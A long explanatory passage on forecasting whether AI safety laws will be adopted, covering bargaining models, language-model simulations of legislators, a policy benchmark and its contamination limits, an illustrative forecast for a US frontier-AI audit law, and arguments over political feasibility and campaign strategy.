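| Democrats in Congress | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The prediction is (5 + 9 + 32) ÷ 1.2, or about 38, which means a fairly weak law. If an accident doubled the issue's salience for Democrats, the prediction would rise to 49, even though nobody had changed their mind about what the law should say.

The weighted mean predicts what a deal would contain, but not whether one will be reached. In Krehbiel's model, a president who prefers 10 would veto this compromise if current law is at 0.

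For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and co-authors ran one of the largest comparisons of models that predict political decisions, using 66 proposals from the European Commission. *Evidence with insight*, the book's chapter by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, reports that the best predictor was the average of the actors' positions, weighted by each actor's power and how much it cared about the issue. Models based on formal rules, such as who proposes and who votes, did worst as a group, and Bueno de Mesquita's model did only slightly better. His model had matched or narrowly beaten its rivals in a smaller test in 1994, but Schneider and his co-authors attribute that result to luck.

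They think the weighted mean did well because EU governments try to reach unanimous agreement even when a majority could outvote the rest. Coalitions change from issue to issue, so the majority may need the support of a losing government next month. It therefore makes sense to offer that government concessions rather than damage the relationship with threats.

Congress has more stable coalitions than the EU, and its parties often gain from denying each other a victory. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to who can block a bill in Congress than the EU results suggest. Formal rules also matter more in some EU negotiations than in others. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, studied negotiations in which failure would have been very damaging. The weighted mean again did well, but so did a model of the formal procedure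 that accounted for the damage from failure.

The inputs may matter more than the choice of formula. In computer simulations, Junge and Koenig (2007) found that errors about participants' preferences hurt predictions more than errors about the process. Preferences also change, as OpenAI's did over SB 53. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, by Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, documents such shifts during talks on 28 Commission proposals. A forecaster studying an American audit bill would probably do better to find out what the 60th senator would accept than to refine the model.

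### Language models as clerks and legislators

Language models can help forecasters find relevant bills, even if they don't make the forecast themselves. In *LegiGPT*, Yun and Lee (2025) used one to pick out the transport bills among those proposed in South Korea's National Assembly, then used a separate statistical method to relate the bills' outcomes to their sponsors' politics and districts. Selecting bills this way could also help with AI safety, where the base rate of passage can change a lot depending on which bills a researcher counts.

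A more ambitious use is to have a language model play a legislator. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses language models to simulate the votes of individual members, whereas *The European Union Decides* covered negotiations between governments. One danger is that the model's own political bias affects its votes. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told a range of models to pretend to be members of the US House and vote on 1,221 real measures. The models' votes covered nearly the whole range between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the more conservative and Llama 3.2 1B among the more liberal. A forecast from a simulated Congress could therefore depend on which company's model the researcher used, unless each simulated member closely follows a real member's record.

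Simulating floor votes also doesn't help with most bills, because they fail before reaching the floor. Even a model that predicted every floor vote correctly couldn't predict which bills a committee chair would allow to reach one.

### GPS-Bench

GPS-Bench, the benchmark that Le and colleagues released in September 2026, tests language models on AI policy specifically. It contains the full text of 1,233 laws, bills, orders and other official documents from around the world. Its main tests use cases that people labelled or whose outcomes are on the official record. People labelled 679 cases, and a language model labelled another 4,235 that serve only as extra training material.

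Models can train on measures from before 2024 and are tested on those from 2024 onwards. A random split would make the test easier, because a model could learn from a 2025 law how politicians had come to see a 2024 bill.

To predict which measures would pass, Le and colleagues used an existing model, a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data officially ends in September 2021. They gave it each measure's name and a summary, after removing phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "signed into law".

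The predictions were scored by balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight however rare either is. If 5 of 100 bills pass, someone who predicts failure every time gets 95 right but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, the average of 0% for the bills that passed and 100% for those that failed.

A model can have a high balanced accuracy and still produce many false alarms. If 5 of 100 bills pass, a model that correctly identifies 4 of the 5 successes and 76 of the 95 failures scores 0.80. But it also predicts that the other 19 failed bills will pass, so only 4 of its 23 predicted successes (17%) are correct. A forecaster who read its prediction that a bill will pass as an 80% chance would be badly wrong.

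### What jurisdiction alone can predict

The model scored 0.80 from the bill alone and 0.89 with earlier events added, while a rule using only jurisdiction scored 0.86. The jurisdiction rule does well because the adopted and failed measures in the data come largely from different places. The model's 0.80 might therefore largely reflect where each measure came from, and with earlier events it beat the rule by only 0.03. Jurisdiction can't help a forecaster choose between two bills in the same Congress, so neither of the model's scores is strong evidence of how well it would do at that task.

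A test on 329 American bills comes closer. Le and colleagues gave three language models only the bills' titles, because the summaries of most US bills revealed the outcome. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Titles contain very little information, and a human expert might not do much better. But if summaries also revealed outcomes in the main test, its score of 0.80 is too high.

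Earlier events plausibly help prediction because they can show that a bill has political pressure behind it. But they may also reveal which bills were important enough for someone to write about. When Le and colleagues assembled a set of recent bills, the only failed bill initially dropped out because nobody had published an analysis they could use to identify its earlier events.

### The pilot with simulated stakeholders

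Before GPS-Bench, Le and colleagues built a pilot that had a language model play the people and organisations with a stake in a policy. Each simulated stakeholder was supposed to pursue a weighted sum of goals:

U = α × re-election + β × party success + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × AI safety

The Greek letters are weights, and ε is usually small. In an invented example, a senator gives re-election a weight of 0.4, her party 0.2, the economy 0.2, national security 0.1 and AI safety 0.1. A training licence would do nothing for her re-election (0), annoy her party (−1), hurt the economy (−2), help national security (+1) and make AI much safer (+2). The weighted sum is −0.3, so she opposes it. If an accident then makes the licence popular enough to be worth +2 for her re-election, the sum rises to +0.5 and she supports it, although her view of AI safety hasn't changed.

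Each stakeholder rated its stance on a measure from −2 to +2 and said how much it cared. A simulated government then weighted these answers by electoral power and estimated the measure's probability of adoption.

Le and colleagues tested a model on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, describing each one without hinting at the result. The model predicted 37 correctly (77%), with a Brier score of 0.11. It was right on 95% of cases with clear incentives and 66% of the harder ones. It gave a 35% chance to an AI anti-discrimination law that passed, and 62% to a ban on using algorithms to coordinate rents that failed. When a different model reworded the descriptions in two ways without changing the facts, accuracy was 79% with one version and 73% with the other.

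A score of 0.11 is good, but the usual comparison with 0.25 makes it look better than it is. Le and colleagues coded partly adopted and pending measures as 0.5, so someone who always answers 50% gets those exactly right. Six of the 28 cases they list are of this kind. If the 20 unlisted cases include a similar share, always answering 50% would score about 0.20 overall. They also counted any forecast from 25% to 75% as correct for these measures.

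The same kind of simulation produced the chances for a training licence and a reporting duty, which both jumped to 82% after a simulated attack on the power grid. Le and colleagues call these scenario estimates because there is no real outcome to check them against. They consider the direction of the change and the order of the measures more meaningful than the percentages. A sample briefing in the paper gives a frontier training licence a 4% chance, compared with 8% in the simulation when AI was a niche issue.

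The best evidence for the pilot's reasoning is that its prediction flipped in all five real cases where Le and colleagues reversed the main incentive. For example, the model predicted that a vetoed frontier AI bill was likely to pass once the description placed it a week after a catastrophic AI attack. This suggests the model wasn't just reproducing the real outcomes. It doesn't show that a real legislature would respond the same way, because the model was following incentives the researchers had written into the description. The researchers have since replaced the pilot, and include it in the paper "as provenance, not as a current claim".

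More elaborate simulations haven't clearly helped. In a later study of the 2022 chip export controls, ten simulated stakeholders sent each other 270 arguments over ten rounds, and no stakeholder changed its position. A single model that saw every stakeholder at once also predicted whom a policy would help or harm more accurately than separate models that each played one stakeholder.

### When the model already knows the answer

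A language model asked to forecast an old bill may reproduce the bill's outcome from its training data instead of predicting it, a problem researchers call contamination. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining details can still identify the bill. For example, a frontier safety bill with liability rules in a state full of AI companies is almost certainly California's SB 1047.

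Le and colleagues checked for contamination by asking models about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right, and the GPT-3.5 model got four, although its training data is supposed to end in 2021. Some of those four answers could have been good guesses, but they cast doubt on whether the model was forecasting in the main tests. A small Qwen model got only one right, yet it could reproduce many events from after its training cutoff, so passing such a check doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Le and colleagues also report a score of 0.96 for a version with simulated stakeholders, but they treat it as an upper limit because of contamination.

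The obvious solution is to use bills introduced after the model's training data ends. The trouble is that newer models leave fewer bills to test them on:

| Model's knowledge ends | Bills introduced later | Usable, with a known outcome | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 87 | 19 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 64 | 10 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 26 | 1 | 0 |

Le and colleagues found only two other recent failures, both withdrawn international measures. The most capable models, which might forecast best, are therefore the hardest to test fairly.

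Le and colleagues plan to score 68 pending predictions after 3 January 2027. This avoids contamination, because the models can't have memorised the outcomes, but the sample may include too few successful measures. If the measures pass at the federal rate of 2.5%, only one or two will become law. With two successes, missing one would lower a model's balanced accuracy by 0.25, so a single bill could change whether the model looked skilful.

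A larger test could start with the new Congress. When a member introduces an AI bill, researchers could record the language model's probability that it will pass, the base rate, and the forecast of a simple model that uses only the sponsor's party and committee. By January 2029 they would know the outcome of every bill and could check whether the language model had a lower Brier score than the two simpler methods.

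## How is a forecast for one measure put together?

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a federal statute requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers will be enacted before the 120th Congress ends on 3 January 2029. The forecaster decides exactly what counts, finds a base rate, and works through the ways the measure could pass. Every probability here is a guess to illustrate the method, and should be replaced with an estimate based on the kinds of evidence described alongside it.

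### The question and a starting range

The question could read:

> Between 3 January 2027 and 3 January 2029, will the US enact a federal statute that requires at least one company to have an independent private body audit its AI safety practices? The company must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement can be in any bill and can take effect later. Executive orders, voluntary audits, reviews by government agencies, and laws that only allow an agency to require audits do not count.

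This wording excludes Gottheimer's bill, because the National Security Agency would do the reviewing. The closing date could also matter. President Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on 5 January 2025, two days after the Congress that passed it ended. An audit law signed that late would resolve this question as no.

To set a starting range, the forecaster can begin with the 2.5% of federal AI bills that become law, but that figure misses bills that pass inside other bills. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) found in *More Effective Than We Thought* that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they estimate that about half of all bills that become law do so inside other bills, so counting these doubles the 2.5% to 5%. The top of the range is 12.5%, the probability Laplace's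 rule gives for a new Congress passing any binding frontier safety law.

### A separate audit bill

Suppose there is no major new AI incident. A bill mainly about frontier AI would then have to clear these steps:

| Step | Illustrative chance | Evidence that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves an audit bill | 70% | The new chair's agenda, and how often chairs advance bills that their party's leaders support |
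| The House passes it | 80% | A count of declared supporters, and past votes on similar bills |
| The Senate passes the same audit duty | 25% | What the 60th senator would accept |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 43% | What he says about this bill, and his record on bills with some Republican support |

Each chance assumes that the bill has cleared the steps above it. The 43% combines a 40% chance of a signature with a 60% chance of a veto, of which Congress overrides 5%. Multiplying gives

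0.70 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.06.

The first two numbers are far above the averages for Congress. Time magazine reported in 2014 that about 9.4% of bills pass committee, and according to Brookings (2017), the number of bills the House passed in 2015–16 was 13.5% of the number its members introduced. But those averages include many bills that the majority never wanted, while this forecast is about whether *any* audit bill advances in a House whose leaders want one. Ted Lieu, who joins that leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the measure doesn't depend on Trahan's bill alone.

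### A must-pass bill

Congress could also put an audit duty into a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the defence authorisation act, which has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the final approval needed to include three chip export bills in that year's act. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed.

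Putting a measure in the defence act can get it past a veto. Trump vetoed the act that contained the National AI Initiative Act, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021.

Suppose no separate audit bill becomes law. The forecaster might give congressional leaders a 40% chance of seriously trying to attach an audit duty to a must-pass bill, the duty a 10% chance of surviving the negotiations, and the final bill a 95% chance of becoming law. Multiplying these gives about 4%. The forecaster could better estimate the 10% from a list of the AI provisions that members tried to attach to past defence acts, showing which survived.

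Either route can produce the law, so the combined chance is

0.06 + (0.94 × 0.04) = 0.10, after rounding.

The 0.94 is the chance that the separate bill fails, and multiplying by it avoids counting the same success twice. The 4% must also be estimated on the assumption that the separate bill has failed. Senators who blocked that bill would probably object to the same text in a defence act, so it would be wrong to use the chance that an uncontroversial provision survives.

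### With and without a major incident

An accident could change every step at once, so the forecaster estimates the path again assuming one happens. The accident has to be defined as strictly as the main question. It could be defined as an event before July 2028 in which an AI system causes at least ten deaths or $1 billion of damage in the United States. The Hugging Face breach doesn't count, because the estimates above already reflect it.

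With such an incident, the probabilities of the four steps might rise to 85%, 90%, 45% and 64%, which multiply to 22%. The probability of the must-pass route might rise to 10%. The chance of adoption by either route would then be 0.22 + (0.78 × 0.10), or about 30%. A list of past accidents and what Congress did after each would be better evidence for these numbers.

If the chance of an incident is 25%, the law of total probability gives the overall forecast by weighting each scenario by its chance:

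(0.25 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.10) = 0.15.

The result is 15%, slightly above the starting range, so the forecaster needs reasons to think this measure has better odds than others in its reference class. The reasons include a Democratic House, sponsors from both parties and OpenAI's support. Someone who finds them weak, given Trump's opposition to new rules, should go back to around 10%.

### Market prices and the final range

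The contracts that traded in June 2026 covered the outgoing Congress and mostly didn't list audits, so the forecaster can't use their prices to check this estimate. A new contract on any binding federal AI safety law before January 2029 would be more useful. If it traded at 20%, and the forecaster thought that 60% of such laws would require audits, the market's implied chance would be 12%, which is close enough to 15% to leave the forecast unchanged. An implied chance of 3% would be a reason to look for information that the traders have and the forecaster missed, though traders in a thin market may have no extra information.

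The final forecast also needs a range to show how much it depends on guesses. A pessimist might give the law a 5% chance without an incident and 20% with one, and put the chance of an incident at 15%, which gives 7% overall. An optimist who used 15%, 40% and 35% for the same three estimates would get 24%. The forecast is then 15%, with a range of 7% to 24%. Only the 15% is used to calculate a Brier score.

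### Does breaking up a forecast make it more accurate?

There is little evidence that multiplying the chances of several steps improves a forecast. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online review, found that most of the relevant experiments tested something else, such as splitting a sales trend into parts. It suggests that four forecasters could run a small test of the method on yes-or-no questions in under six hours.

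MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents a year in the United States were typically off by a factor of 93, and the multiplied ones by a factor of 1.9. But for the number of immigrants from Argentina, multiplying raised the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. The method helped with very large, unfamiliar numbers if the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

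The evidence for splitting a forecast by scenario is somewhat better. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by considering a related event and what would follow from it. The second method produced more accurate answers, which also changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. But answering general knowledge questions is very different from forecasting a Senate vote.

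Recent tests have used AI models as forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave a model 500 questions, each with three to five related sub-questions that had already been researched and forecast. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with the sub-questions. But they also gave the model extra research, so the improvement may not come from breaking up the question.

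Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. Simply telling a model to break up a question had no measurable effect. Asking for a base rate first may have helped a little. Asking the model to use Bayesian reasoning made its Brier score about 0.03 worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking whether people's estimates differ more when they are built from parts than when they are made directly. For the audit law, several people could each write down a direct forecast before seeing the steps, then estimate the probability of each step and multiply. If the direct forecasts run from 8% to 20% and the multiplied ones run from 1% to 40%, the direct forecasts are probably the better guide. The steps are still useful for showing where people disagree.

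### Common errors

Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps as if they were independent can give the wrong forecast. Suppose each chamber has a 50% chance of passing an audit bill, and both would pass it if voters are worried about AI, but neither would otherwise. The chance that both pass it is 50%, not the 25% that multiplying gives.

Links between steps can also make the product of their probabilities too high. Suppose a bill that lets stricter state laws survive has a 95% chance of passing the House and a 15% chance in the Senate, while a version that overrides those laws has a 40% chance in the House and 35% in the Senate. Each version has about a 14% chance of passing both chambers. A forecaster who multiplies the first version's House figure by the second version's Senate figure gets 33%, but neither version has both of those chances.

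Listing too many steps can make a forecast too low. If a forecaster lists ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, which seems generous, the product is 11%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. People often forget how much success at one stage should raise the chances at the next. Some stages can also be skipped. For example, House leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote.

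Errors in the steps multiply as well. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that overestimating two parts by 20% each makes the product 44% too high. With four parts overestimated by that much, the product is more than twice what it should be.

**Forgetting a route.** Without the must-pass route, the audit forecast would be 10% instead of 15%.

Forecasters can make the mistake of counting the same news twice. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the company's support for the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* mentioned it again that November. Suppose the endorsement justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5, which would raise a forecast from 15% to 21%. A forecaster who does this after each article ends up at 28%. The later article also reported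 that Anthropic and Microsoft had floated similar ideas, which was separate news.

### A grant programme and a training licence

The same method gives very different results for a statute that funds at least $50 million of AI safety research grants and for one that requires a licence for large training runs. These numbers are illustrative too:

| | Research grants | Independent audits | Training licence |
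|---|---|---|---|
| House committee approves | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| House passes | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| Senate passes | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| Signature or override | 80% | 43% | 15% |
| **Separate bill becomes law** | 18% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Must-pass route, if that fails | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |
| **Total without an incident** | 30% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Total with an incident** | 38% | 30% | 6% |
| **Overall forecast** | 32% | 15% | 2% |

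The high committee figure for grants has some support, because bills on federal AI research cleared the House Science Committee in 2026. The main advantage grants have over audits is their better chance on the must-pass route. If audits had the same 15% chance on that route, their total chance without an incident would double to 20%. If audits instead had the grants' 80% chance at the president's desk, their total would rise only to 15%. A forecaster comparing the two measures should therefore check how often research programmes and duties on companies have each survived in past defence acts.

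The licence is unlikely to be adopted mostly because of its poor chances in the Senate and with the president. If a separate licence bill had the audit bill's chances in the House, its forecast would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%. If it had the audit bill's chances in the Senate and with the president, its forecast would rise to 1.9%. About four-fifths of the licence's overall 2% comes from the incident scenario, compared with half of the audit forecast and less than a third of the grant forecast. Better estimates of the chance of an accident, and of what Congress would do after one, would therefore improve the licence forecast most.

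The odds also depend on whether the measure is worded as a licence to train a model or a licence to release one. Gottheimer's bill has a Republican cosponsor, Mike Lawler, and would generally make a model's release depend on following the National Security Agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk. That is close to a licence for release, which is probably more likely to be adopted than a licence for training.

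### Signs that should move the forecast

Forecasters should adjust a forecast in proportion to how much more likely a piece of news would be if the law were going to pass than if it weren't. Announced plans are usually about as likely either way, as the Senate talks of September 2026 were. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carry out a stated intention within three months.

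A long list of sponsors is better evidence, but here it mostly helps predict a step that the bill would probably clear anyway. First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, found that 22% of House bills with at least 218 sponsors became law between 1999 and 2016, compared with 3.5% of all bills. But of the 307 bills with that many sponsors that would have made a significant policy change, 198 got no further than introduction.

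The changes below are illustrative and start from 15%. They can't simply be added up, because several of these signs would probably appear together.

| Sign | New forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves an audit bill | 18% | The forecast already assumed that this was likely |
| At least 218 House members sponsor one | 17% | The Senate and president are the harder steps |
| Four Republican senators sponsor mandatory audits | 30% | The bill could then reach 60 votes |
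| Trump says he would sign mandatory audits | 40% | Republican senators would probably follow him |
| The White House formally threatens to veto an audit bill | 7% | An override needs 11 Republican senators |
| One chamber's defence bill contains an audit duty | 25% | Negotiators could still remove it |
| The final defence bill contains one | 90% | Only the last votes and the president remain |
| A major incident occurs before July 2028 | 30% | This is the forecast for the incident scenario |
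| No committee has approved an audit bill by the end of 2027 | 8% | Half the time has gone, though Congress often passes bills late |

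## Should a low chance of adoption count against a policy?

A low chance of adoption is a reason to put less effort into a policy if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. It doesn't show that the policy is bad, or that nobody could get it adopted. People often call a measure "politically infeasible" without making clear which of these claims they mean.

### What "infeasible" means

*The prediction of political feasibility* (1969), an early article on the subject, proposed a method for estimating feasibility as part of policy analysis. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that people used "political feasibility" much less precisely than "technical feasibility". He calls a proposal feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints. The political constraints come from limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits,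 and institutions.

Majone wants anyone who calls a measure infeasible to name the constraint. For example, they should say that the 60th senator would vote against a training licence, rather than that Washington isn't ready for one. He also warns against calling a measure infeasible when it is only politically damaging. A ban on superintelligence is still feasible if a president could sign it but would lose donors by doing so.

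*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines an outcome as feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. On this account, hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out, while soft constraints, such as institutions, culture and other people's motives, only make it less likely. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) defends this account.

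Opposition in Congress is a soft constraint. Silva gives the example of American healthcare reform, which he says would need only majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes reform harder than Silva suggests, but not impossible. A ban on superintelligence is feasible in the same sense, however unlikely it is.

A law requiring developers to prove they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model would face a harder obstacle. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and Congress can't solve it by passing a law. It might still become possible, just as, in Silva's example, someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today but could after studying it.

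Feasibility also depends on who is acting. A senator can support a ban just by voting for it, while a small campaign group has to persuade the senator first. David Wiens objects to the account because resources are limited, so a group might be able to win either of two reforms but not both. Silva replies that we should judge each reform separately and weigh them against each other later. That seems right as a definition of feasibility, but a group with resources for only one campaign still has to choose between the reforms.

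A group deciding whether to back a policy should check what a forecast of its adoption assumes. Suppose congressional leaders have a 10% chance of pushing for a training licence and a 20% chance of succeeding if they do, and the licence can't pass unless they push for it. The forecast is then 2%. But leaders deciding whether to push for it should use the 20%, since the 2% is low mostly because they are unlikely to try.

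### Chance multiplied by effect

The usual argument for pursuing likely measures is that advocates have limited money, staff and political favours, so they should multiply each measure's chance of adoption by the good it would do and choose the measure with the highest result. The table uses this method with the chances and hand-coded effectiveness scores from Le and colleagues, plus invented weights for how much harm each measure addresses.

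| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Score | Harm addressed (invented) | Score with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Election deepfake disclosure | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Frontier licence | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 100 | 6.4 |
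| Broad AI liability | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |

The licence moves from fifth place to first. 

That result depends on the invented weights, and especially on the assumption that companies would leave their most expensive safety measures out of voluntary commitments. If the commitments addressed the same harm as the licence, they would score 17, which is higher than the licence's score. Using Le and colleagues' chances of adoption, the licence scores higher only if it would prevent more than about 11 times as much harm as the commitments.

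The multiplication also treats the whole chance of adoption as the result of advocacy, but a campaign changes only part of it. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of the measure it supports by 1.5. Voluntary commitments would rise from 85% to 89.5%, and the licence from 8% to 11.5%. These gains are similar, although the commitments started out more than ten times as likely. Multiplying each gain by effectiveness gives 0.9 points for the commitments and 2.8 for the licence, so the licence is the better cause even before counting the extra harm it addresses.

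A very low chance of adoption is still a serious drawback. The same campaign would raise the chance of a reporting duty from 50% to 60% but the chance of a ban from 1% to only 1.5%, so the ban would have to do 20 times as much good to be equally worth campaigning for. The campaign might achieve even less for a licence or a ban, because developers would probably respond by lobbying harder.

An advocate can sometimes improve a policy's chances by redesigning it. In a sample briefing, Le and colleagues estimate that phasing in a licence over three years and supporting affected workers would raise its overall score from 0.03 to 0.19. The inputs are again hand-coded, and the licence would take three years to apply in full, which is a long time in AI development.

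*Designing Politically Feasible Solutions* separates three questions that people can confuse when they redesign a policy to improve its chances of adoption: what a proposal needs at minimum to be adopted, how much one can hope to achieve, and which design would have the best chance if nothing else mattered. Someone who keeps weakening a licensing proposal until it passes has answered only the third.

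### Why ask for something unlikely?

A forecast can help to bring about the failure it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), with the example of a sound bank that collapses because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. If a published forecast gives a bill a 5% chance of passing, and this persuades donors to fund something else and senators to stay away, the chance might fall to 2%. If the bill then fails, the forecaster will look accurate.

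A high forecast may also hurt a bill's chances by prompting its opponents to act. Small prediction markets on AI bills probably influence few senators, but a forecast commissioned by a major donor could have a large effect. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate estimates of the bill's chances with and without a funded campaign.

Supporters of ambitious proposals also hope to shift the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. This range is often called the Overton window, after Joseph Overton, who described it. If senators hear serious people ask for a ban on superintelligence, mandatory audits may start to look moderate.

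The evidence for this is mixed. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested a related idea in experiments on animal rights and climate activism. A radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for a moderate group, but its demands did not. The experiments also measured support for groups, which may not translate into votes for a bill.

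Another worry about modest measures is that passing a weak law uses up the attention a stronger one needs. Congress passed a law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and didn't overhaul it until 2016, even though regulators had failed to ban most uses of asbestos under it. So far, weaker state laws on frontier AI haven't prevented a stronger one, since Illinois required audits after California and New York had passed laws that required less. But Illinois was building on other states' laws, while Congress would have to revise its own.

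Unlikely proposals can also be worth working on because politics can change suddenly. The licence would score 0.66, the same as the robocall ban, if it had the chance of adoption that Le and colleagues' simulation gave it after a grid attack. That increase is too uncertain to plan around, but a smaller one could still justify some preparation. If there is a 15% chance of a political opening, and having a bill ready raises its chance of passing during one from 10% to 40%, drafting it early adds 4.5 percentage points to its overall chance of passing.

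### Changing minds or working with them

Some AI safety campaigners think a lack of political will is the main obstacle. They argue that companies and governments already know of useful measures they haven't taken, so another policy paper adds little. Many officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, and one meeting rarely changes anyone's mind. So several independent groups should keep explaining the same danger and asking for the same thing.

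These campaigners also distrust safety measures promoted for reasons other than the danger they address, because an official who doesn't understand that danger has little reason to defend a rule once it becomes inconvenient. Sceptics reply that governments have usually restricted dangerous technologies only after seeing clear harm, so advocates would do better to draft laws and wait. The campaigners answer that an accident won't persuade people who haven't already been told what it would mean.

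Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, gives more weight to what governments already want. Jess Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was responding partly to the Paris summit of 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. One of her suggestions is to treat political interest as fixed and look for policies that also serve other goals:

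- Using AI to develop vaccines could protect people against pathogens designed with AI, and would appeal to ministers who want growth and innovation.
- Monitoring AI capabilities would help a government understand foreign threats as well as dangerous models.
- Planning for AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure would be useful even to officials who doubt the more extreme risks.

Whittlestone insists that the other benefits must be genuine, and opposes introducing safety policies under false pretences. But none of the three would stop a company from training a dangerous model. She also recommends persuading officials and the public to care more, and preparing regulation for when they do. No single organisation could do all of this well, but several could divide the work, which partly answers Wiens's objection about limited resources.

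The political scientist Charles Lindblom made an older case for modest steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that policymakers can't foresee all the consequences of a large reform, so they should make small changes and correct their mistakes as they go. This is good advice as long as the mistakes can still be corrected.

### Barnett's closing window

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait for the politics to improve. He considers a limit on training that relies on governments tracking AI chips and gathering them into monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that could make such a limit harder to adopt or enforce, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

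Five of the developments are political, and he considers three reversible: AI companies' influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible enforcement. He considers only one of the ten technical developments reversible and five almost impossible to undo, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A measure's poor chances of adoption may therefore be temporary, but later changes could make it permanently useless.

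The difference between training a model and running it explains much of this. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that fit into about a terabyte. Once someone has copied a model's weights, inspectors can't confirm that every copy is gone. Preventing the training is therefore much easier than controlling the model afterwards.

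The calculation can include timing. In a hypothetical case, a limit on training has a 1% chance of adoption in 2027 and a 10% chance in 2033, but there is a 50% chance that nobody could enforce it by 2033. The chance of an enforceable limit in 2033 is therefore 5%. If starting to track chips now raised the chance that enforcement would still be possible to 70%, the chance of an enforceable limit would rise to 7%. That gain of two percentage points is larger than the limit's 1% chance of adoption in 2027.

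Barnett therefore recommends measures that stop well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund ways to monitor what chips are used for, and make developers report their models' capabilities. He thinks the costs today would be relatively small. Chipmakers might disagree, because he also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers.

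Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether they have one year left or ten. He acknowledges that the argument applies less to liability and basic reporting rules, because they don't depend on comprehensive monitoring of training.

### The risk of acting too early

Early rules can be wrong, and a legislature may not return to fix them for decades. Better algorithms, for example, could quickly weaken a fixed limit on training computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years.

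Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules could also delay useful products or push developers to countries with less oversight. They add that a general principle of caution doesn't specify what a government should regulate. But they agree with Barnett that waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time, because capable institutions take years to build. They propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while giving governments the staff, information and flexible powers to regulate later.

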